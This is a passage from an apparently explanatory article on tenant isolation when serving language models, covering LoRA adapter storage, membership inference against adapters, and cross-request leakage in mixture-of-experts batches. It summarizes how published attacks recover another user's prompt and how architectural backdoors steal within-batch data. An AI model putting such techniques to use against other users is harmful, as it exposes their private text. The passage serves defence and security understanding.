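If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Adapting two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers takes about 8.4 MB at 16 bits per number. Storing these adapters for 300 tenants needs about 2.5 GB, compared with 4.2 TB for 300 full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model.

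When the contractor sends a question, the server combines the base model with the contractor's adapter only, so text that a rival's adapter has memorized does not affect the calculation. This is a stronger separation than a label in a shared index, but it still depends on the server choosing the right adapter. The server should base that choice on a signed credential. It must also keep each adapter's cached states separate, because states computed with one adapter are wrong for another. vLLM therefore includes the adapter's identifier in the hash of each cached block.

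An adapter is small, but it can still reveal its training data to anyone who can query it. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The best attacks scored 0.775 under cautious training settings, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The attacks were stronger when they compared the adapted model with its base model, which anyone can do if the base model is public.

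Earlier work suggests that adapters memorize less. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal et al., 2022) found that training only the model's final layer was the method most vulnerable to the extraction attacks known at the time, and that smaller adapters were less vulnerable. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, Pydi et al., 2025) found that LoRA adapters of higher rank memorized more, though the increases shrank as rank grew.

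These studies attack an adapter through the model that uses it, so they apply across tenants only when one customer can reach another's adapter. The remaining danger is within a single tenant. If the contractor's adapter was trained on personnel files, any employee who uses the assistant may be able to extract their contents. Access rules for individual documents don't carry over to an adapter, so a firm should train it only on material that everyone who uses it may read.

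### Requests in the same batch

A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch because the processor works more efficiently that way. In principle, each request's result doesn't depend on the others, but in some mixture-of-experts models it does. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

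The dependence arises if each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch. A common limit is the average load multiplied by a margin. With 64 tokens, 8 experts, one expert per token and a margin of 1.25, each expert takes at most 64/8 × 1.25 = 10 tokens. If the router's first choice for 12 tokens is the same expert, two of them have to go to another expert or skip the layer, and other customers' text may affect which two.

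Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that one user's request could change the model's output for another user's request in the same batch. They tested this in what they describe as a toy setting, and proposed defences such as shuffling the requests and leaving more spare capacity. The attack can make the other user's answer wrong, but it doesn't disclose that user's text.

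In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) went further and recovered a victim's whole prompt. Their attack exploited expert choice routing, in which experts pick tokens from the batch, so how each token is processed depends on the others. It also relied on how one software library broke ties between equally ranked tokens. The attack took about 100 queries per token on average, and the total grew with the square of the prompt's length.

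This attack would be hard to repeat on a commercial service. The model was a two-layer version of Mixtral, which normally lets each token choose its experts, without a limit that depends on the batch. The attacker's requests also had to share a batch with the same victim prompt repeatedly. At 100 queries per token, a 200-token prompt would need 20,000 shared batches, but a customer normally sends a question once.

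Other batch effects occur on unmodified software. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines (2025) sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, with random sampling turned off. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers differed because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depended on the number of requests in the batch. The contractor's answer can therefore vary with how busy other tenants are, but this reveals at most the load on the server, not what anyone wrote.

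In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built a program that checks whether a model's calculations keep the requests in a batch separate. They were looking mainly for models deliberately altered to steal or change other users' text, but the program also flagged more than 200 models on Hugging Face in which information passed between requests unintentionally. These models stored numbers in a coarser format to save memory and derived the rounding scale from the whole batch, so a large value in one request affected the precision of all the others. This does not establish that an attacker could read another user's prompt.

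Providers can make a model's output independent of batch size, but this slows the model down. In a test by He and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 42 seconds with calculations that gave the same result for any batch size. That is a large slowdown just to hide the server's load from tenants, so a firm that runs an unmodified model with ordinary routing would do better to put the effort into the memory checks that Cloudflare lacked.
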